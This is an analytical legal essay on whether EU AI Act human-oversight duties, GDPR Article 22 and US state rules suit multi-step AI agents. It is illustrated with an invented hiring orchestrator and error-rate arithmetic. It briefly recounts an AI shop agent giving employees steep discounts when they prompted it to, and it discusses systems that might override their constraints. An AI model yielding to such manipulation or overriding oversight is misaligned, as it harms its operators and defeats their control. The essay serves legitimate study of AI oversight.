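# What human oversight laws assume about AI systems, and where AI agents break the assumptions

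## What the law asks of a human overseer, and how an assumption hides in a duty

In laws on artificial intelligence, human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system while it is in use and can intervene. The best-known duty of this kind is in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit. Article 14 requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to suitable staff.

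Lawmakers wrote both articles before AI agents came into wide use. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step task using tools, with limited human involvement. The oversight duties implicitly assume that someone can stop the machine, that a person can understand its output in time to act, and that an identifiable person or company answers for each decision. These assumptions look reasonable for a program that scores one CV and waits for a recruiter to read the score, but they are much less obvious for an agent that scores the CV, writes to the applicant and moves on to the next one.

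### What an AI agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot send an email or change a record. To make an agent, developers put ordinary software around the model and give the model a list of tools, such as an email account or a database, with a set format for requesting each one. When the model's output contains a request in that format (a tool call), the software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next request. This loop runs until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit that the developer set. The software uses credentials that a person or company issued, so its requests look to the email service like those of any authorised user.

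Bigger jobs need an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task and passes parts of it to other models or agents. Those parts often run on other companies' machines. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) counts tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users among the components of an agentic system, along with the model.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties that distinguish an agent from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The ability to change things outside itself matters most for oversight, because an agent may have already emailed a bad answer to somebody, whereas a chatbot's bad answer stays on the screen until a person acts on it.

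Agents can also fail without making any one conspicuous mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a small office shop that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run for a month in 2025. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock reasonably well. But it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they prompted it to, and ended the month at a loss. An overseer looking for a single faulty output would have found many small sales instead.

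The AI Act does not use "agent" as a legal term, but Nannini and colleagues show that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. They add that when an agent runs on another company's general-purpose model, the law treats the agent and the model as separate objects, each with its own duties. Article 14's oversight duty applies to the agent, not the model, and only if the agent's use is high-risk. Many agents therefore fall outside it. In Nannini and colleagues' mapping, an agent that writes code or drafts sales emails triggers other rules but not Article 14. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

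### An invented example: 1,200 applications in four hours

The following employer is invented, along with all its numbers. In January 2028 it puts an orchestrator into service to handle applications for a large hiring round. The orchestrator processes 1,200 applications in four hours and performs ten actions on each:

1. retrieve the application
2. check for earlier applications by the same person
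3. extract the text of the CV
4. obtain a score for the CV
5. obtain a score for the applicant's written answers
6. store the scores
7. mark the applicant as invited or rejected
8. draft a message
9. send the message
10. close the file

That makes 12,000 actions, or one every 1.2 seconds on average. Every applicant receives one message, either an interview invitation or a rejection.

Four outside companies supply the models and tools. One runs the general-purpose language model that plans the work and drafts the messages, another runs the scoring model, a third hosts the applicant database, and a fourth provides the email service. Two recruiters are the overseers. They have a stop button and a screen with a log of the run.

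In the Act's terms, the employer is the deployer, the body that uses an AI system under its authority. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Which of these five organisations is the provider depends on who assembled the system and whose name is on it.

### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

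Under the basic duty in paragraph 1 of Article 14, providers must design and develop high-risk systems so that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can effectively oversee them for as long as the systems are in use. Because compliance with this design duty depends on what happens in use, good test results before launch are not enough to establish it. Article 14 also does not define "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts effective oversight with duties on documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy, where testers can set a threshold or work through a checklist, neither of which suits effective oversight.

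Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as the provider intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality and accuracy.

Paragraph 3 says oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the drafters plainly had in mind that some systems would act with less direction than others. Providers can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the hiring example, a software rule that pauses the run after fifty rejections until a recruiter approves more would be a built-in measure. An instruction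 to the employer to check every twentieth application by hand would be a measure for the deployer. The words "when technically feasible" apply only to built-in measures, so a provider who cannot build a measure into the software still has to ensure oversight through measures the deployer carries out.

Paragraph 4 has the most content. Providers must supply the system in such a way that the overseers are enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

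- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it;
- (c) correctly interpret the output, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- (d) decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
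- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a "safe state".

Requirements like point (e) are uncommon. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

All five points describe abilities. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of how large a penalty courts can enforce while oversight stays effective, points out that Article 14 therefore requires that a human be able to override the system but does not require that a human be present. Paragraph 5 supports this reading, because there the drafters did require human action. It covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people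 have separately verified it, though Union or national law can lift that rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Lawyers call this arrangement a human in the loop, because a person must act before each decision takes effect.

Article 14 contains no such rule for hiring. The two recruiters may instead be "on the loop", meaning that they watch the run and can intervene, while 1,200 messages go out that neither has approved. Other laws may be stricter with the employer, particularly Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits decisions based solely on automated processing.

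### The employer's side, and recital 73

Article 14 binds providers. The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and two of its paragraphs matter most here.

Under paragraph 2, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is the most demanding of these requirements. A recruiter who can see that the run is going wrong but needs a manager's permission to pause it would probably not have enough authority.

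Under paragraph 5, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that following those instructions may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for product safety) without undue delay, and "suspend the use of that system". After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the others. Another paragraph requires the employer to tell all 1,200 applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them.

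Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use the system in line with its instructions, and Article 26(3) preserves their freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording would be odd if deployers had nothing to implement, so Gardhouse and colleagues go further than the text when they argue that providers must design for oversight and specify measures but deployers need not implement them. Their argument about monitoring is stronger. The deployer's duty to monitor depends on the provider's instructions, so if the provider writes only three vague sentences about oversight, the deployer's duty is vague too.

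Recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. The recital on oversight, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73* page, describes the kind of machine the drafters had in mind more explicitly than Article 14 does. Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system has operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it is "responsive to the human operator". The system should also include mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene" to avoid negative consequences, or to stop the system if it does not perform as intended.

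### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. Older guides give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for systems like the one in the hiring example, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed that date. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's final vote on the regulation in June 2026. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

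The adopted text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, fixes two dates for the chapter sections that contain Articles 14 and 26:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The invented employer starts using its system in January 2028, so the Act covers it. If it had put the same system into service in November 2027 and made no significant design changes afterwards, Article 14 would not apply.

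According to recital 2 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers postponed the deadlines because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), complains that the Omnibus moved the deadlines without fixing the Act's design problems. Her examples are standards, conformity assessment and computing thresholds, but the complaint applies equally well to oversight. When the duties begin, agents will fall under wording written before their use spread. Guidance on interpreting that wording may arrive before then. The Omnibus adds Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, alongside Article 14, and a European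 standard on human oversight was in draft in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that, at that point, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

### Finding the presupposition in a duty

A duty to enable someone to do X presupposes that X can be done. Applying this principle takes some care, and Perez's discussion of escalators is a good place to practise.

The law requires a marked stop button beside an escalator. Perez sets out several facts about escalators that make this rule sensible: the hazard is clear, recognising it takes no expertise, pressing the button takes no permission, and stopping the stairs is generally safe. The rule can work without mentioning these facts, and people notice them only when they ask what must be true for the button to work. The rule causes problems only when lawmakers apply it to a machine for which these facts are false.

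The same procedure works on a statute. The reader finds the verb in the duty, identifies who must perform it, and asks what must be true of the machine and of that person's position for them to be able to do so. To check the result, the reader supposes that the proposed assumption is false. If nobody could then fulfil the duty, the assumption is part of the text. If fulfilling it would only be slower or more expensive, the reader has added the assumption.

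Point (b) of Article 14(4) shows that the check can come out negative. A recruiter can be aware of automation bias in front of any machine, fast or slow, transparent or opaque. The duty presupposes nothing in particular about the system. (Whether awareness prevents mistakes is another matter.)

The escalator also shows the limit of the method. A true presupposition makes oversight possible, but people can still fail to exercise it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Everything the rule presupposes about escalators was true that morning.

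### Three assumptions in the wording

Point (e) of Article 14(4) requires that overseers be enabled to interrupt "the system" with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a recruiter to do that, she must have a command that reaches everything that is running, and everything must stop when it receives the command. There must also be a state in which the halted system causes no further harm. Perez notes that the clause leaves much unsettled, including who may stop the system, when, and what counts as a safe state.

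Recital 73 is particularly relevant to compliance. Its drafters wanted constraints that the system could not override, so they had at least considered a system that might override them.

Point (d) adds that the overseer can "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The "or" weakens any assumption that outputs can be reversed, since an overseer who can only disregard an output still has one of the listed abilities. But disregarding an output works only if a person reviews it before it takes effect. Once the orchestrator has emailed a rejection and the applicant has read it, the recruiter can't undo that by disregarding the output.

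**Understanding in time.** Article 14 sets no deadline for intervention, but oversight must be effective while the system is in use and must aim to prevent or minimise risk, and recital 73 describes the overseer intervening to avoid negative consequences. A consequence can only be avoided before it happens, so the text assumes a reaction window long enough for a human to use. This window is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the moment its effect can no longer be prevented.

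The word "minimise" gives the provider some leeway on timing. A recruiter who halts the run after 300 wrongful rejections has spared the remaining 900 applicants, and a lenient regulator might accept that as enough.

Points (a) and (c) require that the overseer be able to "properly understand" the system's capacities and "correctly interpret" its output. The words "properly" and "correctly" imply that a correct interpretation exists and that a trained person can reach it. This is a stronger assumption than that the output is readable, since a recruiter may be able to read a score of 62 out of 100 and still have no idea what it measures.

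**Ownership.** Article 14 refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and Article 26 requires them to have authority. This presupposes that the deployer can assign authority over the system. If the scoring company can change its model overnight and the employer has no say, the employer cannot give its recruiters authority over that change. The text does not strictly presuppose that every decision has an owner, because somebody can hold the oversight role without being answerable for each of 1,200 outcomes.

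Article 26(5) also assumes that the deployer can identify and inform the provider. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules for serious incidents apply to the deployer, with the necessary changes. Article 25(4) requires the provider and the companies whose models or tools go into the system to agree in writing on information and technical access, but these rules still depend on one central provider.

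Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar view of stopping and understanding. They write that Article 14(4) presupposes a control framework that is difficult to establish for agents. It "(naively)" assumes that overseers can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. Data protection law makes a similar assumption. According to a contribution to Verfassungsblog (2025), the right to human intervention assumes that a human can step in and solve or mitigate the problem if an automated decision fails.

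### A belief about machines, or a condition on using them

A good reply is that the drafters assumed nothing about agents and only set a condition for them to meet. A building code that requires every room to have a fire exit bars people from using rooms without one, but it doesn't assume that every room has one. Under Article 14(1), high-risk systems likewise "shall be designed and developed" so that people can effectively oversee them. If a provider cannot manage that with an agent, it may not put the agent on the market as a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring.

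Several sources support the reply. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agentic systems whose behaviour drifts untraceably "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act", as one would expect if those requirements are conditions that a system can fail. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws a more constructive conclusion from the same word, "effective". It argues that reactive oversight, in which a person watches and responds, reaches structural limits with agents. If reactive oversight is not enough, the provider's duty grows, because the effectiveness requirement then obliges providers to design for oversight that people prepare in advance. Much depends on that premise, as the paper acknowledges, but the conclusion follows from it.

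The EU's institutions also probably didn't take for granted that people can understand how AI systems reach decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives, as a reason for the law, that it is "often not possible to find out why" an AI system made a decision, and mentions hiring as an example. A public web page is modest evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" is more ambiguous. A regulator can use it to demand more than a stop button from a fast and consequential system. A provider can use it to argue that a working stop across four companies' services would be disproportionate, and that a button that pauses the orchestrator is enough. The phrase appears in paragraph 4 but not in paragraph 1, so the best way to reconcile them is to let proportionality adjust the five abilities while treating effective oversight as a minimum. Under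 this reading, a provider may offer a weaker stop if it adds another safeguard, such as a delay before messages go out, but it may not use proportionality to justify removing every means of preventing harm.

On balance, the conditional reading fits Article 14(1) better than the reading on which the drafters were describing machines, but it does not remove the assumptions. The Act bans some practices outright in a separate article, and lawmakers did not put hiring software there. They classed it as high-risk, to be sold and used subject to requirements. That makes sense only if they expected providers to be able to meet the requirements, since a requirement that no system of a certain kind can meet is in effect a ban on that kind of system. Their expectation may have been right for the CV-sorting programs they knew, and wrong for orchestrators that also write to the applicants.

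Both readings therefore depend on the same facts about what people can do with a running agent, but they differ in what follows if people cannot oversee it effectively. If effective oversight is a condition, the hiring run is unlawful in its present form and somebody has to redesign it, perhaps by holding all 1,200 messages until a recruiter releases them. If regulators take the listed abilities as given and check only that a button and two trained recruiters exist, the run goes ahead and oversight becomes what the 2025 Verfassungsblog contribution calls an "empty shell". No authority can enforce Article 14 against a hiring system before 2 December 2027, so unless the Commission takes a position in its guidelines sooner, providers will design their agents without knowing which reading will prevail.

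## Whether there is one system and one decision to oversee

Article 14 gives the overseer powers over "the high-risk AI system" and its "output". The invented hiring run has two models, a database, an email service and an orchestrator, and it produces ten results for each applicant. Before the two recruiters can oversee it, someone has to determine which components make up the system and which result is the decision. In EU law, the AI Act's classification rules largely determine what the system is, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the main rules on automated decisions about people.

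### How an agent becomes high-risk

Outside product-safety law, an AI system is high-risk when its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Classification therefore depends much more on what the provider writes about an agent than on how the agent works. The provider must also classify the agent before putting it on the market, and so before any customer has used it.

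A program that only sorts CVs is easy to classify, but a general-purpose agent that reconciles invoices and also reads job applications is harder. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but does not explain how to classify one with many uses. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

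The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address general-purpose agents. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid using the agent for hiring would not help a provider whose advertisements show it ranking job candidates. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and points out that many providers mention recruitment in their marketing.

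In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the software trade association BSA objects to the presumption. It argues that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, so the Commission's draft guidelines turn a test of purpose into a test of capability. This overstates what the Commission asks for. Providers have to describe the limits on use clearly and coherently in all their materials, but they don't have to make misuse impossible. BSA does have a point about the words "reasonably foreseeable". The Act uses them for misuse, which is by definition outside the intended purpose, and the Commission acknowledges this two paragraphs earlier.

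The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

If the employer bought a general office agent, whose provider had properly excluded hiring, and turned it into the hiring orchestrator, Article 25 would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with the duty to design it for oversight. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate in such cases. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus specified that the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It does not have to do any of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

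The draft guidelines and this exception in Article 25(2) together give the provider of a general agent an incentive to exclude hiring from the agent's permitted uses. A careful exclusion keeps the agent out of the high-risk category, and it probably also frees the provider from helping an employer who ignores the exclusion. That employer must then design oversight for an agent it may know very little about.

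Adding a human does not change the system's classification. The European Commission reasons in its draft that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, so the system would still be high-risk even if the employer had a recruiter approve all 1,200 outcomes. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could escape the duty to enable oversight by promising that someone would oversee the system.

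### Parts that are exempt alone and high-risk together

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise fall under Annex III. A provider can use this exemption, which the Commission calls a filter, if the system is meant only for one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
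- preparing for an assessment that comes later

The filter is never available to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as reliability or performance by automated means.

The European Commission gives examples of both exempt and high-risk hiring tools. A tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a searchable database is exempt. So are tools that schedule interviews, acknowledge applications or check a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. A tool that scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview is high-risk.

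Several of the ten actions in the invented run would be exempt if a company sold them separately, including extracting text from CVs and checking for earlier applications. But an error in one of these seemingly harmless actions can change the outcome for a candidate. If the extraction tool drops the second page of a CV, the scoring model scores only part of the candidate's record, the total can fall below the threshold, and the orchestrator then sends a rejection.

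Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system where their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The guidelines expressly extend this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Components keep their exemption only if they are "genuinely separable" and do not feed outputs that materially influence the individual case. The CV extractor feeds the score, so it would lose its exemption within the run.

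The hiring run would be high-risk anyway because it contains a scoring model, so a credit example better shows what the rule adds. A lender's agent might use one tool to sort an applicant's bank transactions into categories, another to add up regular outgoings, and a third to fill in either a loan offer or a refusal. None of the tools produces a credit score, but the agent refuses everyone whose outgoings exceed 60% of income. Together, the tools evaluate creditworthiness, which is an Annex III use, but a lawyer who looked at each tool separately might have cleared all three.

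BSA objects here too, and the draft's wording supports it on one point. Paragraph 75 treats the combination as high-risk, but paragraph 90 also classifies a component as high-risk once it is part of such a combination. Read literally, this could burden a company that sold a harmless CV extractor because of what a customer later built with it. BSA wants the Commission to follow Article 25 instead, so that whoever creates the high-risk use is responsible for it. This would be fairer to the supplier, and recruiters would still oversee the same system, because the combination would remain high-risk for whoever assembled it.

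Deciding where the system ends is a bigger difficulty. BSA complains that "material influence" has no reliable limit and could extend to an entire business process. In the hiring run, the email service probably falls outside the system because it only carries messages. The applicant database is less clear, because a search that returns the wrong person's earlier application can lead to a rejection. The appliedAI Institute, which discusses a similar recruitment platform with features from several suppliers, advises organisations to document and justify where they draw the system's boundary. This is sensible, but it lets companies draw the boundary themselves, and they benefit from a small system. The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend is a better starting point. It covers the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A company that has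 listed everything the agent reads from the applicant database will find it harder to leave the database out of the system.

So EU regulators can treat the hiring run as one system, and probably will if the Commission keeps its draft. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) concludes that a modular or agentic design does not exempt a system from classification. But the scoring model and the database remain on different companies' machines, even if the law treats them as one system.

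### Where data protection law finds the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

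The invented employer falls fairly clearly within Article 22. Nobody acts between the score and the rejection, and recital 71 of the GDPR gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The case is harder if the employer adds a recruiter who presses "send" on each message, because the decision could then be either her click or the score she nearly always follows.

The EU Court of Justice faced this problem in Case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the dispute. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about the score it had given the lender. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied the score and the lender chose what to do with it.

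In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could deny having decided anything, and the lender could be asked for an explanation but would usually not know how the score was produced. Treating the score as a decision put the duty to explain it on the agency, which did know how it was produced.

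In the hiring example with the added recruiter, SCHUFA would let a court treat the scoring company's output as the decision if the employer followed it in nearly every case. The ruling is harder to apply when an agent combines many signals, because it concerned one score from one agency. If an orchestrator adds up five equally weighted scores from five companies, the employer may draw strongly on the total without drawing strongly on any one score. The orchestrator then most plausibly makes the decision, since it turns the scores into a result. A court could reach that conclusion, but it would have to extend SCHUFA to do so.

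### Other definitions of the human part

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. EU data protection regulators had already warned that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside Article 22, so the new definition is a modest change. The Act made a larger change by generally permitting significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health information.

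California is more exact about what the person must do. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. California's separate regulations on employment discrimination also cover tools that merely facilitate a human decision.

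Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law and takes effect in January 2027, covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. Human oversight comes mainly after the decision, when a person who has received an adverse outcome can ask for human review.

These laws give different answers if the employer in the example has a competent recruiter study and decide every case with the scores in front of her:

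| Law | What brings the hiring tool within the rules | Effect of the recruiter deciding each case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An intended purpose listed in Annex III | None on classification |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Takes the employer's decision outside, though a score she follows closely may stay inside |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Takes the decision outside |
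| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Takes the tool outside if she meets all three conditions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Probably none, if the scores still influence her |

California's three conditions closely resemble the abilities in Article 14 and the competence and authority in Article 26. But an employer that meets them in California falls outside the rules on automated decisions, while one that meets them in Europe is still covered by the AI Act and has done part of what it requires. A company that operates in both places could therefore be correct in describing the same recruiter at the same screen as proof that no automated decision exists in California, and as the overseer of an automated system in Europe.

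### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a way to sort these arrangements by what happens if the human does nothing. If the process cannot produce a decision without a person's contribution, that person is constitutive, or in the loop, and works like a gate. If the process produces decisions by default but a person can prevent or change them, that person is corrective, or on the loop, and works like a switch.

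A well-known scale of automation places a computer that acts only with human approval one level below a computer that gives the human limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind. The difference matters in the hiring run, where the orchestrator finishes five applications a minute. If both recruiters go to lunch for an hour, a system that needs their approval sends no messages, but one that they can only veto contacts 300 applicants.

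A gate is not automatically safer than a switch. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it is a necessary step in the process but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux therefore argue that Article 14, which requires people with a real capacity to intervene, may protect applicants better than the gate that Article 22's wording suggests. Their argument holds when the person at the gate is careless and the person at the switch is well prepared, but it doesn't show that a switch is better when both are equally careful. For rejection emails, a gate has the advantage that nothing is sent until someone approves it.

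Baum and Laux also define human oversight as a corrective role. This fits most of Article 14 but not paragraph 5, which bars the deployer from acting on a biometric match until two people have verified it. That verification is a precondition for acting, yet the drafters put it in the article on oversight. The mismatch hardly weakens Baum and Laux's distinction, because they do not set out to interpret the Act's own terms and they accept that one person can hold both roles. But their definition is not an accurate summary of Article 14.

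The label depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process, which is their most useful point for agents. Their example is a driver who must confirm lane changes but can only override the car's choice of route, and so is a gate for one process and a switch for the other. In the hiring run, suppose a recruiter must approve the selection criteria before the orchestrator starts. She is a gate for the run, since nothing happens without her, but at most a switch for any particular applicant. An employer that tells a rejected applicant "a human approved this" is describing her approval of the run, not the rejection the applicant is asking about.

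The law helps to choose between these boundaries. Article 22 of the GDPR protects a person against a decision about that person, so the relevant process is the handling of one application, and approving the criteria is not enough. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the system in use, so a switch that stops the whole run can in principle satisfy it. The same lunch break can therefore be a problem under the GDPR but acceptable under the AI Act.

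### How small errors add up

Even if everyone agrees that the decision about an applicant is the final invitation or rejection, that result depends on everything before it. Assume, purely for illustration, that each of the ten actions has a 1% chance of an error serious enough to matter to the applicant, that errors are independent, and that no later step repairs them. The chance that all ten actions go right is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one serious error is the remainder:

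1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

For 1,200 applicants, this means about 115 people with at least one serious error, including about five with two or more. To bring the rate per applicant down to 1%, the employer would need an error rate of about 0.1% at each step. A supplier that advertises its tool as 99% accurate may be honest, but the tool's 1% error rate would be about ten times too high for this run.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. If the same applicants suffer errors at every step, perhaps because their CVs have an unusual layout, only 12 people (1% of applicants) are affected. If no applicant suffers more than one error, 120 people (10%) are affected. The independent estimate of 115 is therefore close to the worst case for the number of people affected. But it doesn't account for who they are, and errors affecting 12 people with the same disability and the same inaccessible CV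 format may be a more serious problem than errors scattered across 115 people.

Errors can also cluster by run. Suppose each of the ten tools has a 1% chance of being broken for a whole run, for instance after a faulty update. An average of about 115 people per run are still affected, but about nine runs in ten have no errors, and in the rest everyone is affected. A recruiter who checked five runs and found no errors would therefore have learned little about whether the sixth had any.

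Real agents also repair some errors by adjusting their plans when a tool returns an odd result, which lowers the figure. But they can also build further work on a bad result, so the error rate at later steps may rise above 1%. The calculation shows how quickly a respectable error rate per step becomes a poor one per person, but it is not a forecast of how real agents will perform.

### What to check: the plan, the steps or the outcome

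The recruiters could check the plan before the run starts by reading the ten actions, the selection criteria and the interview threshold, and they could set binding limits on the orchestrator. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement. It takes little effort, because one correction protects every applicant, and it is the best moment to find a bad rule, such as one that rejects everybody with a gap in employment. But it does not prevent errors in carrying out a good plan, which account for the 115. Agents also revise their plans along the way, so the orchestrator may not follow the plan the recruiters approved.

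Checking each step would catch more of those errors if the reviewers recognised them, but two people cannot do 12,000 checks in four hours. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for moving oversight towards the orchestration layer, where the agents interact. In the hiring run, this would mean watching how results pass from one tool to the next instead of inspecting every tool. Reviewers might see in the orchestrator's log that a ten-page CV became one page of text. But the log usually contains only the number for a score, so a fault inside the scoring company's model could leave no sign there.

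Even a perfect check of every step would miss some harms. Suppose the employer invites applicants whose two scores add up to at least 120. An applicant who writes in her second language deserves 62 for her CV and 61 for her answers, a total of 123. Each scoring step marks such applicants two points too low, so she receives 60 and 59, a total of 119, and is rejected. A reviewer who tolerates differences of up to five points would find no serious error in either score, and the estimate of 115 does not include her.

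A recruiter who checks outcomes one applicant at a time won't see the problem either, because a total of 119 is below 120 and the rejection follows the rule. The pattern appears only when somebody compares invitation rates between groups of applicants. Baum and Laux therefore separate monitoring individual decisions from reviewing aggregate patterns, and suggest giving the two tasks to different people. The recruiters with the stop button would monitor individual decisions, and somebody with the figures for the whole run, and preferably for earlier runs too, would review the patterns.

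Outcome checks are better at showing that a run is faulty than at protecting each person in it. If a recruiter examines every twentieth application in full, she looks at 60, and under the original assumptions she can expect between five and six of them to contain a serious error. The chance that her sample contains none is only about 0.2%. If she recognises the errors, she has good reason to hold the run. If she corrects only the sampled applications, about 109 other applicants will still be affected by serious errors.

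A run like this one therefore needs more than one checkpoint. A reasonable arrangement would be for the recruiters to approve the criteria, make the orchestrator hold the messages, sample the finished applications and compare outcomes between groups before anything goes out. Article 14 permits this arrangement but does not clearly require it, because paragraph 3 makes the choice of measures depend on risk, autonomy and context.

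### How far courts can stretch "decision"

A lawyer might reply that none of this is a serious problem for the law, because courts can ask which act determined the result, whatever label a company puts on each step. SCHUFA is strong evidence for this reply. The Court looked past the lender's formal refusal to the credit score that led to it, even though Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention credit agencies.

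The European Commission takes the same approach in its draft guidelines on AI systems that manage workers. For people who already have jobs, it reads "decisions" as "any act or omission attributable to the employer" with material effects on the worker, including cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system. For recruitment, the Commission reaches a similar result by reading "evaluate candidates" broadly enough to cover a tool that appreciably influences the process without determining who is hired.

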